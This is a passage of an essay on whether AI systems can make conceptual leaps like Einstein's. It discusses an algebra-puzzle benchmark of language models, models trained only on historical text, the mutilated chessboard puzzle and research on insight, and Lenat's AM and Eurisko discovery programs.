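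The same reasoning applies to physical imagination. Einstein may well have used it, but that does not show that every route to general relativity requires it, and the ordinary origins of most of his principles suggest that much of his route did not. The pulsar discovery is less useful for understanding the rest of Einstein's case, because Bell Burnell found an unexpected signal that other people could explain with existing physics. Einstein had to see a problem where Poincaré and Minkowski saw a choice between acceptable fixes, and then change the concepts to solve it. Duede and Friedman are also asking who deserves credit for a discovery after it has been made. A capacity can be inessential in their sense and still determine whether someone finds an idea in eight years or never finds it.

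## Testing models for the leap: an algebra puzzle and training on old texts

Zahavy argued for his claim without an experiment, and Farmer answered him with a single episode. Shi and colleagues set out to measure one ability a model needs to make the leap, which is to drop the most natural answer when something rules it out and then construct a correct one. They wrote algebra puzzles for which a program or a proof establishes what the natural answer is, that it is wrong, and what the right answer is.

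### A puzzle whose obvious answer is wrong

The smallest puzzle has three sets. The model can see the first and last, which contain one element each, but the middle set is hidden. An arrow from the first set marks one element of the hidden set, and every element of the hidden set has an arrow to the single element of the last. An operation sends each element of the hidden set to an element of the same set. It leaves the marked element in place, and applying it twice returns every element to where it started. The model has to list the elements of the hidden set and state where the operation sends each one.

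The simplest answer is that the hidden set contains only the marked element, so the operation does nothing. Category theory, which studies systems of sets and arrows like this one, has two standard recipes for filling such a gap from the visible tables alone. In this puzzle, one recipe copies the first set and the other copies the last. Both sets have one element, so the recipes agree, and Shi and colleagues take the shared result as the default.

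They then require that the operation move at least one element and that the hidden set have at most three. The marked element, M, cannot move, so the operation must move some other element, X. It cannot send X to M, because applying it again would give M instead of returning to X. So X goes to a third element, Y, and Y goes back to X. The hidden set therefore has exactly three elements, one that stays in place and two that swap. Renaming the elements would not change this structure.

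There are 25 ways to fill in the tables using at most four elements and following the basic rules. Three are correct, differing only in the marked element's label, so a random guess succeeds 12% of the time. Harder puzzles string several hidden sets together, or use operations that restore the elements only after a larger prime number of repetitions. In the hardest, a random guess would succeed about once in 1.6 billion attempts.

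### How the models did

Shi and colleagues tested fourteen models on 259 puzzles, worded as neutral stories with invented vocabulary. They gave each model a puzzle in separate conversations, with and without the constraints. The version without them, called calibration, showed whether the default was that model's natural answer. In a third version, the matched control, the extra rules required the default, for example by allowing the hidden set only one element. A model that fails the control probably can't handle this kind of problem, so its failure on the main puzzle would be weak evidence about its ability to make leaps.

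Three commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the default in 106 of 108 calibration calls and the correct answer in 159 of 162 constrained calls. They also passed all 54 controls. The commercial models were tested only on the nine basic puzzles, several times each, but two smaller open models, gpt-oss 20B and Qwen3 32B, solved about nine in ten of the larger puzzles.

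Across all models, only one of 13,300 constrained answers was the default. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because wrong and unfinished answers also count as departures from the default. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answer without written reasoning, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 constrained answers. On puzzles where the two standard recipes give different results, these two models produced one of the two defaults in about two thirds of the calibration calls. With the constraints added, they abandoned the defaults but solved only 10 of 1,120 puzzles.

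Written reasoning seems to matter more here than size. Qwen3 8B, which reasons before it answers, solved 77% of the basic puzzles, despite being about a ninth the size of the two models that almost always failed. The models also differ in their training, which may explain part of the gap. When Shi and colleagues let four reasoning models write up to 18,000 tokens instead of 12,000, correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432. Wyeth had expected long written reasoning to disappoint, but it did not on this narrow task.

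### What the models did not have to find

The results are evidence against the idea that language models can only produce the completion their training makes most natural, but they are much weaker evidence against Zahavy's argument. The smallest puzzle can be solved in a few lines of deduction, and Zahavy grants that models are rapidly mastering deduction. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary symbolic solver would pass too. For six of the nine basic puzzles, their program took at most 2.1 seconds to generate each puzzle and certify it by checking every answer within the size limit.

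They also supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to find both. He chose to treat equal fall as an exact rule, and nobody told him that the answer would consist of ten numbers at each point. Every constraint in the puzzles is also true, but Einstein worked for years under a false one, that space around the sun is flat.

Shi and colleagues show precisely how an early choice can block later progress. If the hidden set may have up to four elements, two structures fit the rules. One is the three-element answer, and the other adds a fourth element that the operation leaves unchanged. Suppose a later rule allows only one element to remain unchanged. Anyone who chose four elements must then reopen that choice to continue. Einstein had to do something similar in November 1915, when he gave up the assumption of flat space. Shi and colleagues prove that such blocked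 paths exist, but they have not yet tested whether models reopen the earlier choice when they reach one.

### Asking a model that has read the answer

A more direct test would be to give a model the physics of 1907 and ask for a theory of gravity. But every current model has been trained on many accounts of general relativity, and hiding the names may not be enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation. One pair set Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The model chose correctly in 87% of trials with the real names. When the experimenters renamed every quantity, it scored 48%, no better than chance.

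Relativity was the exception, which the model got right every time whatever names were used, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable from its algebra. Two of the five episodes were artificial controls, and the score on these also fell, from 83% to 25%. Losing meaningful names therefore hurt the model even where it had no famous episode to remember, so memory may explain only part of the drop in the other cases.

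### The proposal to stop the clock

Several people have suggested solving this by keeping the discovery out of the training text. *"Turing Tests" for an AI Scientist* (2024) proposed an early version, in which an agent would have to rediscover known results. It might work out Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism from a simulator, or find Huffman coding, a method of compressing text, from a large sample of characters. Each test would give the agent only a dataset or a simulator, since wider knowledge could reveal the answer. General relativity doesn't fit this format, because Einstein drew on much of the physics of his time.

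Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, proposed giving a machine everything people knew before a great discovery. Developers would have to finalize their training method before a committee told them which discovery it had chosen. The machine could ask for the results of experiments that were possible at the time, and it could give up. Historians of science would write the questions, which must not contain the answer or suggest that one exists.

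Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) quote his question as one reason to build "vintage" models, which learn only from old text.

The library's cutoff date matters a great deal because Einstein had published the principle of equivalence and the bending of light by 1911. A complete library of that year would therefore contain the best candidate for a leap in the development of general relativity. A model that went on to reach curved geometry and the final equations would have achieved a great deal, but it would not have had to decide that the field in an accelerating box is gravity. A test of that decision would need a library that ends before Einstein's review article of 1907.

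### The models built so far

Several groups have trained models on old text. Besides their own model, talkie, Levine and colleagues list Ranke-4B, Mr. Chatterbox and Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla's project on whether a model can go beyond the physics of 1900. Hla's models include GPT-1900 and GPT-1905, whose training text stops just before special relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose cut-off is close to the one Hassabis named.

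| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900 |
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion tokens | 1905 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 |

Hla's work comes closest to the proposed experiment. After GPT-1900's general training, he trained it further on old physics texts and then used reinforcement learning on experiments that contradict nineteenth-century physics. According to the model's description page, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the prompts present evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, or the radiation from hot bodies, and the model has to reason about why its physics can't explain it. This version's best physics score during training was 0.58, and a later version did better.

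Explaining why an old theory fails is only part of what Einstein did, since he also had to replace it. The prompts also point to the anomalies that turned out to matter, whereas a physicist in 1900 had many unexplained results and no way of knowing which would need a new theory.

Talkie's training data includes texts about relativity, so it cannot be used for Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier. The closest test to discovery that they report uses programming problems in Python, a language that appeared about sixty years after the model's cut-off. They gave vintage models a few example programs and allowed 100 attempts at each problem.

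The models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. It applied the old idea of an inverse operation in a completely unfamiliar language. This is real generalisation, but a small step by the definitions used here. Performance on these problems improves slowly as the models get larger.

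### Later knowledge gets in

Keeping text written after the cutoff date out of the training data is difficult. Old documents can carry wrong dates, and an old book may contain a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to the description page *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 was also trained on some text written after 1900, so Hla trained a stricter version.

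A single popular article about relativity in the training data could spoil a test of discovery, although a few documents from after the cut-off hardly matter for most purposes. Luo and colleagues check for leaks by using 2,344 historical events to measure TypewriterLM's knowledge and test whether it stops at the cut-off. This kind of check can detect leaked information about a later war, but it may easily miss a single leaked idea in physics.

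Modern software can also introduce later knowledge into a model trained on old texts. Levine and colleagues found that recent AI systems for reading scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts into the transcription. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its answers, then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this shapes talkie's behaviour in ways that don't belong to 1930. Luo and colleagues avoid some of this by restricting the answers in their conversational training to words from historical documents. The problem is most serious in reinforcement learning on physics puzzles, because whoever decides which explanations to reward already knows quantum theory.

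### There is not much old text

A corpus with no leaks can still be too small. Mr. Chatterbox was trained on 28,035 Victorian books, or about 2.93 billion tokens after filtering, while modern models are trained on trillions. Willison (2026) calls the model weak in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*.

Much of the old text also contains transcription errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT from 2022. If so, few people would expect even the best vintage model now in prospect to produce a new theory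 of gravity.

The situation is worse for physics. GPT-1905 learned from English text and talkie from mostly English text, but Einstein published in German, and the review article that Grossmann found for him was in French. Transcription software that makes many errors on an ordinary page is likely to do worse on equations. There are projects in other languages, such as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) for Polish before 1918 and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) for Classical Chinese, but a fair test of whether a model could arrive at general relativity would need the German, French and Italian scientific journals with their formulas intact.

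GPT-1900 can also take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, so Einstein's calculations of 1912 would not fit.

### How much the prompt gives away

Someone has to tell the model what to work on, and the choice of question can supply much of the answer. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) say that AI for physics lacks the critical skill of posing the right question or inventing the right principle. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. For the last group, which includes general relativity, they put a question mark in place of an example by AI.

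Benrimoh and colleagues want questions free of hints, but one of their own examples shows how hard this is. They suggest asking a machine with the knowledge of 1905 to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this before 1905, and physicists came to accept it because of relativity. A model given this question would learn from it that moving clocks run slow, one of the theory's most surprising predictions.

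A better test might measure which hints a model needs. Zahavy concedes that a model could plausibly derive the final equations from the assumptions available in 1915. An experimenter could give a model all of those assumptions, remove them one at a time, and record when it starts to fail. If it failed only once the principle of equivalence was removed, that would be good evidence that this principle was the leap. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest a different graded score, based on how close the machine comes to a physical quantity such as an orbit, but the old astronomers' system of circles on circles would also score well.

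### Reading success and failure

If a model whose training texts contained no trace of general relativity arrived at the theory from a neutral prompt, it would be very hard to argue that language models are structurally incapable of conceptual insight. The strength of this evidence would depend on how many attempts the model needed and who picked out the good one, since a person who knows the answer can find it among a million wrong ones.

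Failure would be much less informative. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could fail their test and still make great discoveries with today's much larger body of text. They add that human brains managed with far less, so one might expect a good enough design to do the same. That is a fair criticism of how efficiently models learn, and Wyeth makes it too, but it doesn't show that a model with more data would be unable to make such discoveries.

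A matched control like the one Shi and colleagues used would help. Levine and colleagues have built part of one, a "modern twin" of talkie that has the same design and used the same amount of training computation but was trained on text from today's web. If a modern twin of a 1907 model could not work through general relativity even after reading explanations of it, we could learn nothing about leaps from the old model's failure to invent the theory.

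### A cut-off in the recent past

Researchers can avoid the shortage of text by using a later cut-off. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes several families of models with recent cut-offs, including TiMaGPT, a set of twelve small models whose training text ends at different years between 2011 and 2022. Their builders wanted forecasting models that could not have seen the events they were predicting. The same approach can test whether a model can make a discovery, as long as the discovery is recent.

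In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) did this in two fields. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result dated after the model's training cut-off.

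They also calculated how many false statements a model would make for each such discovery. Suppose that, given everything in the training text, each plausible new candidate has probability p of being true. A model that proposes such candidates should then produce p/(1 − p) discoveries for every falsehood. When p is 0.9, that is nine discoveries per falsehood, but these are safe extensions of what people already know. When p is 0.01, there are 99 falsehoods for every discovery. A more ambitious model therefore has to make more mistakes, and it needs some way to separate them from the discoveries.

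Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. Their main experimental finding was that models with more of these one-off facts made more discoveries. Many one-off facts suggest that many true facts are still missing from the data. Similarly, if a birdwatcher has seen a hundred birds and ten were the only ones of their species, she can estimate a 10% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. One-off facts had a weaker effect when repeated training on the same data made the models' probabilities less accurate. Builders of vintage models may run into this problem too, because they have few texts and may train on them repeatedly. Hla's stricter GPT-1900 went through its physics texts five times.

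These models made discoveries that were new to them, and nobody had to collect the texts available in 1907 to test them. But every answer was a chemical formula or an edit to a DNA sequence, in a format the experimenters had chosen. A model could find a new material this way, but it could not propose a different way to describe materials.

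## The mutilated chessboard: insight as a search for better terms

Nearly all the difficulty of the mutilated chessboard puzzle lies in finding a different way to describe it. The philosopher Max Black published the puzzle in 1946, and it is small enough for psychologists to watch people find that description in the laboratory. A chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two neighbouring squares. Can 31 dominoes cover all the remaining squares?

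Most people start by placing dominoes. With some care they can fit 30, but the two squares left over are never neighbours. It is natural to blame the arrangement and try another, but there are far too many to go through by hand. Dominoes can cover an intact chessboard in 12,988,816 ways, and laying out one every minute, day and night, would take about 25 years. The mutilated board also has a great many arrangements that fall one domino short, and each failure rules out only that arrangement.

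The proof that no covering exists is short. Neighbouring squares have opposite colours, so every domino covers one black and one white square, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the mutilated board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

This proof uses only two numbers, the counts of uncovered squares of each colour, and not the positions of the dominoes. Each domino lowers both numbers by one, so the difference between them stays at two, but on a fully covered board it would be zero. The same argument works for larger boards and for any two missing squares of the same colour.

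### How far programs get without the colours

In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy set the puzzle as a challenge for theorem-proving programs. The obvious translation into logic can state that a domino covers a square and the one to its right, but it cannot mention colours or count squares, so it cannot express the short proof. In *Creative Solutions to Problems*, McCarthy (1999) called a solution creative if it involves concepts that appear neither in the statement of the problem nor in the general knowledge around it. He admitted that the colours are a borderline case, since chessboards have them, but most people dismiss them as irrelevant at first.

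McCarthy's colleagues competed to find the least creative proof. Shmuel Winograd of IBM found one that doesn't use colours. The top row has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. These leave an odd number of the second row's eight squares, so an odd number must also extend into the third row, and so on down the board. There are seven boundaries between rows, and seven odd numbers add up to an odd number of vertical dominoes. The same reasoning by columns gives an odd number of horizontal dominoes. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. Winograd got the idea from a film about teaching, in which a student started this argument and the teacher interrupted to lead him to the standard one.

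Computers can also settle the puzzle by brute force. One program described the board with 256 yes-or-no variables and proved the covering impossible in 5.3 seconds on a 1990s personal computer. Trying placements is hopeless for a person but feasible for a machine on a board this size. Larger boards are difficult for machines too. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) notes that proofs by resolution, a basic rule for combining logical statements, must grow exponentially with the size of the board. The proofs become compact once they include arithmetic modulo 3, which keeps only the remainder after division by 3. This remainder distinguishes 32 from 30, which parity cannot do because both numbers are even.

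Large boards can also be made manageable without colour counts. In *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021), the straightforward methods also scaled exponentially, but working through the board column by column helped greatly. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) tested solvers specialised for single families of problems. The baseline solved two of five mutilated-chessboard problems, while the specialised solvers solved one, three or all five, depending on the proof format they had to use. They solved all five with VeriPB, which lets the solver count by adding up inequalities between whole numbers.

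### Kaplan and Simon's experiments

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had explained much ordinary problem solving as a search through possible moves. *In Search of Insight* (1990), by Craig Kaplan and Simon, argued that people also solve the mutilated chessboard by searching, but among representations. *Insight Problem Solving* (2012) drew the same distinction more generally. A move problem has a clear starting state, permitted moves and a goal, whereas an insight problem allows several representations, each with its own search space.

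Kaplan and Simon gave each person one of four boards. One was blank, one had the usual colours, one had the words "black" and "pink" on alternating squares, and one had "bread" and "butter" instead. The experimenter gave hints to people who seemed stuck. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as those with the blank board, and needed one hint on average instead of about three. The other two groups fell in between. The words "bread" and "butter" are unexpected on a chessboard and belong together, so they draw attention to the pairing.

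Without such help, people can stay with the first representation for a long time. Kaplan and Simon describe a graduate student who worked for 18 hours and filled 61 notebook pages without solving the puzzle.

They identified four things that can narrow the search for a representation: conspicuous features of the board, prior knowledge, hints and rules of thumb. One especially powerful rule of thumb was to notice what stays the same across failed attempts. When two squares remain, they always have the same colour. If colour had nothing to do with the failures, the two would match only about half the time, and the chance of ten matches in a row would be about one in a thousand. UT Austin's teaching page *the key idea* gives students a similar clue, in the form of a question about whether some important property of the board stays the same as they add dominoes.

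The failed placements therefore contributed to the discovery by providing the data for the search among representations, although none of them was part of a proof.

### Ohlsson's theory of the impasse

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed that the wording of a problem calls up past experience, and with it assumptions that may rule out the solution. In his account, the solver tries everything those assumptions allow and reaches an impasse. The solver may then come to represent the problem differently, either by relaxing an assumption that the problem never stated or by breaking up a familiar group of elements and regrouping them.

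Two puzzles by the writer Edward de Bono illustrate these changes. In one, a gardener must plant four trees so that each is equally far from all the others. This is impossible on flat ground, but the puzzle doesn't require flat ground, so the gardener can plant three trees in a triangle and the fourth on a mound in the middle. In the other puzzle, a woman wants to join four pieces of chain, each with three links, into a closed loop. Opening a link costs 2 cents, closing one costs 3, and she has 15 cents. Joining the pieces end to end means opening and closing four links, which costs 20 cents. But she can treat one piece as three separate links, open all three and use them to connect the other pieces, which costs 15 cents.

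*An Elaboration Account of Insight* (MacLellan, 2011) argues that insight is fast because reformulating the problem gives the solver good rules of thumb, which quickly lead to the solution. Until then, poor rules of thumb misdirect the search.

Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2005) found evidence that solvers constrain themselves. They gave matchstick puzzles to people with damage to the lateral frontal cortex, which they thought helps to narrow the possible responses to a problem. In the hardest puzzles, the solver had to correct a false sum such as III = III + III by moving one stick to turn the plus into a second equals sign. About 82% of these patients succeeded, compared with 43% of healthy people. Experts can acquire such constraints too. A recent proof of a problem posed by Paul Erdős does not use a reformulation that specialists customarily used.

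### Do people feel an insight coming?

If people reach an insight by small steps, we might expect them to feel themselves getting closer. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people to mark their closeness to a solution every 15 seconds on a line from cold to hot. In the first experiment, 26 volunteers worked on five insight puzzles and five multistep problems, such as measuring out 77 ounces of water with four containers. Nineteen gave usable data. The second experiment compared insight puzzles with school algebra, and 39 of its 73 students gave usable ratings.

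The warmth ratings rose more steadily on the ordinary problems. On the measure that took time into account, the average correlation between problem type and the rise in warmth was 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. This means that among pairs of one ordinary problem and one insight puzzle solved by the same person, the ratings rose more steeply on the ordinary problem about 63% of the time in the first experiment and 68% in the second. The difference is real, but it does not cleanly separate the two kinds of problem.

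The students in the second experiment also predicted their own success. Their rankings of the algebra problems were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.40, but the correlation for the insight puzzles was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. They expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solved 34%. Other people's success rates predicted whether a student would solve an insight puzzle far better than the student's own expectation did.

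An earlier study by Metcalfe gives more reason to doubt that a sense of progress is a good guide. On 78% of the problems that people solved correctly, their warmth ratings rose by no more than one point out of ten before the solution. The ratings climbed more gradually when people were about to give a wrong answer. A procedure that kept whichever line of thought felt warmest would have favoured some of the mistakes.

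Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining insight by this pattern of flat ratings followed by a jump. The definition is easy to apply, but we can't learn much from it about how the solution arose. Someone who opens a lock by pure repetition, trying the combinations in order, also feels no closer until it opens.

Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) reported four experiments in which putting thoughts into words interfered with solving insight problems but not ordinary ones. If insight depends on processes that words disrupt, this would support Wyeth's early doubts about models that reason by writing. But later experimenters have not always found the effect, and Kaplan and Simon's participants talked as they worked through the chessboard puzzle.

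### The case for ordinary problem solving

Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba argued in 1981 that there was no evidence for a special process of insight. They used the nine-dot problem, in which people must connect three rows of three dots with four straight lines without lifting the pencil. Even when Weisberg and Alba told people that the lines must extend beyond the square of dots, most failed. Defenders of insight replied that the puzzle also requires other steps, and Metcalfe and Wiebe chose puzzles that needed as little extra work as possible.

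*What makes an insight problem?*, by Edward Chronicle, James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod (2004), belongs to a line of research that attributes much of the difficulty of insight problems to ordinary rules of thumb. On this account, people choose moves that seem to make enough progress and look for other kinds of move only when progress falls short. The nine-dot problem fits this account well. Four lines must cover nine dots, an average of 2.25 each. A solver who stays inside the square can cover three dots with the first line and two more with each of the next two. The running totals of 3, 5 and 7 are all ahead of the required pace, so a solver who judges progress by dots covered sees no shortfall until the last line, which can reach only one of the two remaining dots.

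*Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* later combined the two views. It tested 168 people on a puzzle that required turning five matchstick squares into four by moving three sticks. One hint narrowed the initial search, and another helped people change how they represented the problem. Each hint had little effect alone, but people who received both did significantly better. The initial search space could be so large that people never reached an impasse, and those who changed their representation still faced a difficult search.

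Other recent work weakens the case that a feeling of suddenness comes from a special process. In *What about False Insights?*, people worked out how magic tricks were done. Suddenness correlated at 0.49 with the strength of the "Aha!" experience, but one-step explanations felt more sudden than multi-step ones, however difficult the trick was. The feeling also depends on what the solver already knows. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* describes a comparison in which chess players solved the mutilated chessboard faster than other people and with more certainty, but with less surprise, pleasure and suddenness. The groups did not differ on a coin puzzle where chess knowledge was no help.

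Ormerod and Ross conclude that researchers should study the feeling of insight separately from the process that produces new ideas. Only the process matters to whether small steps can produce a new concept. A change in representation can come from an ordinary search even if it feels sudden.

### How large is the search for new terms?

If Kaplan and Simon are right, repetition can lead to an insight, but only if some steps change the terms of the problem and there is a sign that the present terms are failing. A program that keeps placing dominoes and records only whether the board is full gets the same result every time, so it learns nothing from failure. One that also records which squares remain uncovered has the clue that people used. In other problems, such as the nine dots, the sign may come late. Einstein worked with his Entwurf theory for about two years before giving it up because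 of its faults.

The size of the second search depends on the language in which the solver describes new terms. If the solver can give each of the 62 squares either of two labels, there are 2⁶² possible labellings, or about 4.6 billion billion, far more than the number of ways to cover an intact chessboard with dominoes. If the solver considers only rules that multiply the row and column numbers by fixed whole numbers, add the results and take the remainder after division by 2, 3 or 4, there are at most 29 different labellings. The black-and-white pattern is one of them, but whoever chose this family of rules had already done most of the searching.

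Even the huge space becomes easy to search if the solver looks for two labels such that every domino covers one square of each. If one square is labelled black, its neighbours must be white, their other neighbours must be black, and so on. The remaining 61 labels follow without guessing, because the solver can check each one against its neighbours as soon as it is in place. The hard part is thinking to look for such labels. Kaplan and Simon's rule of thumb can lead a solver to do so, but the solver has to have the rule and apply it to the right features of the board.

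New terms often come from memory or from the display. On a coloured board the useful terms are already in view, and on a blank one a person can borrow them from real chessboards or from the arithmetic of odd and even numbers. Language models have read about the concepts of every field, so they are unlikely to lack terms to borrow. It is less clear whether they notice when their current terms are failing and choose good replacements. The chessboard puzzle can't test this, because its solution appears many times in their training text.

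When no existing concept will do, the solver has to build one, and the theory of search explains much less about how. Ohlsson thinks that principled answers to the questions it leaves open would make it a more complete theory of human problem solving. Gentili argues in a thesis that an unbounded search over representations is uncomputable. A program could still keep adding candidates and giving each more time, and it would eventually find a suitable one if one existed and the program could recognise it, but in general it could not tell when to give up. In practice, someone has to limit the search by choosing the starting terms and the ways to combine them, as the designer of the early concept-inventing programs AM and Eurisko did. This choice can make some insights impossible to find.

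## AM, Eurisko and search for novelty: when discovery programs stall

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, designed AM and Eurisko. His doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), treated discovery in mathematics as a search guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM was designed to start from elementary concepts, find interesting new concepts and conjectures, and build further concepts on those. It had no theorem to prove or fixed problem to solve.

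AM started with 115 concepts, most of them from the theory of finite sets, such as set, list, union and equality. One was the bag, a collection that can hold the same item more than once. The starting concepts did not include numbers. Each concept was a record with headings for its definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth. Most entries under these headings were blank at first, and AM's work was to fill them in and create new records.

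AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising a concept that had very few examples. Each task came with reasons for doing it, which AM used to rate how interesting it was. AM took the highest-rated task, set a limit on time and memory, and ran whichever of its 243 heuristics applied. These heuristics could create a concept, record a conjecture or add new tasks to the agenda.

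### From bags to primes

The path to prime numbers began with a test that compared two lists item by item to see whether they were equal. Few pairs of lists passed, so a heuristic generated looser versions. One ignored what the items were and checked only that both lists ended at the same point, so it tested whether they had equal length.

AM then used a heuristic called Canonize to find a standard form for each list, so that two lists pass the looser test exactly when their standard forms pass the strict one. It did this by replacing every item with the same symbol, T, so any collection of three things became the bag (T T T). Lenat recognised these bags as the whole numbers and named the concept "Numbers".

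AM next restricted its existing operations to the new bags. Pouring two bags together became addition, and multiplication followed. Running multiplication backwards gave the divisors of a number. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), a study by an MIT researcher who partly rebuilt AM, traces the next step to a heuristic. If some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, the program defines the overlap as a new concept. AM found that a number's divisors sometimes form a pair, which led it to the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

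AM also looked at ways of writing a number as a product of primes. The only way for 12 is the bag (2 2 3), since order doesn't count in a bag. AM found exactly one such bag for each number it tried and conjectured that this always holds, which mathematicians call unique factorization. By restricting addition to primes, AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It couldn't prove either statement, and mathematicians had long known both statements.

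### How much of this did AM do?

The step from bags to numbers most resembles a conceptual insight, and is also the most doubtful. Canonize worked only this once. Haase explains that it could recognise only a handful of ways of grouping lists, which Lenat had fixed in advance, and that the bags of Ts it produced had no structure it could work on again. The program also had only a special kind of bag. When Lenat named these bags "numbers", he supplied the idea that (T T T) stands for everything that comes in threes.

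Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider fault in artificial intelligence, the habit of building impressive programs without clearly stating what theory they support. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance. Lenat accepted much of this criticism. He had merged many of the 243 published rules in the code, which left about 150, some of them very large. He also agreed that the passages his critics found obscure were central to how AM worked, because the program wrote and tested tiny pieces of code there.

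AM did construct a definition of primes without being given one, so it was not a fraud. But readers cannot tell from the published rules how much of the route Lenat had prepared. His knowledge of what came next could easily have strongly influenced a heuristic that fires only once, at the most important moment.

### Why AM ran dry

AM kept producing concepts, but fewer and fewer were worth having, and it did not go on to more advanced mathematics. Lenat first attributed this to AM's heuristics, which suited sets, and to its inability to invent new ones when it moved on to numbers.

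Lenat changed this explanation after several years of work on Eurisko. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and Brown gave representation the crucial role and asked where the meaning of a program's concepts really resides. *EURISKO*, which Lenat published in 1983, contains the detailed argument. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short Lisp program, and its heuristics altered these programs. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. If AM replaces "set" with "list" throughout, the result defines a list of lists, which is another sensible concept.

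AM's small changes to Lisp definitions worked at first because Lisp grew out of mathematical logic and can state many elementary mathematical concepts in a line or two. A small change to such a line often gives another concept that mathematicians care about. Lenat concluded that AM had been searching the space of short Lisp programs, and that seen this way, its success looked "much more like a fluke". As AM built concepts on top of concepts, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful.

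So the gains shrank because the language no longer suited the subject. A human mathematician would introduce new terms to shorten the long definitions. AM could name a new concept, but it could not redesign the language it used to write definitions.

Haase adds a second cause. A program that combines its starting concepts only once will soon exhaust them, so it must also be able to combine the results. Canonize did not meet this requirement. But when a program does combine its results, the number of combinations grows quickly. From 100 concepts it gets 10,000 ordered pairs, and feeding those back in gives about 100 million pairs in the next round. The program then depends heavily on its criteria for what is interesting.

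Nobody tested these explanations properly. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because no follow-up experiments had established why it succeeded or why it stopped. The Lisp explanation fits the evidence well, but researchers could have tested it by running AM with the same heuristics and a different programming language.

### Eurisko and its own heuristics

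If AM lacked heuristics for new subjects, the obvious solution was to have the program search for better heuristics, treating them as one more subject. Lenat began doing this in 1976, and the results were terrible. Each heuristic had a condition and an action, either of which could be more than a page of Lisp, and almost any change to code that long breaks it.

Over the next six years he divided the heuristics into many small labelled parts. One part might hold a quick test of relevance, for example, and another what the rule prints at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old kinds of change began to yield useful heuristics again. Eurisko also added new kinds of part, about one for every seven heuristics it found. It therefore had a limited ability to change its own representation, which AM had lacked.

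In one case Eurisko generalised a heuristic by changing "and" to "or" in its test of relevance. The altered heuristic counted as relevant much more often, but it wasn't useful any more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in such tests.

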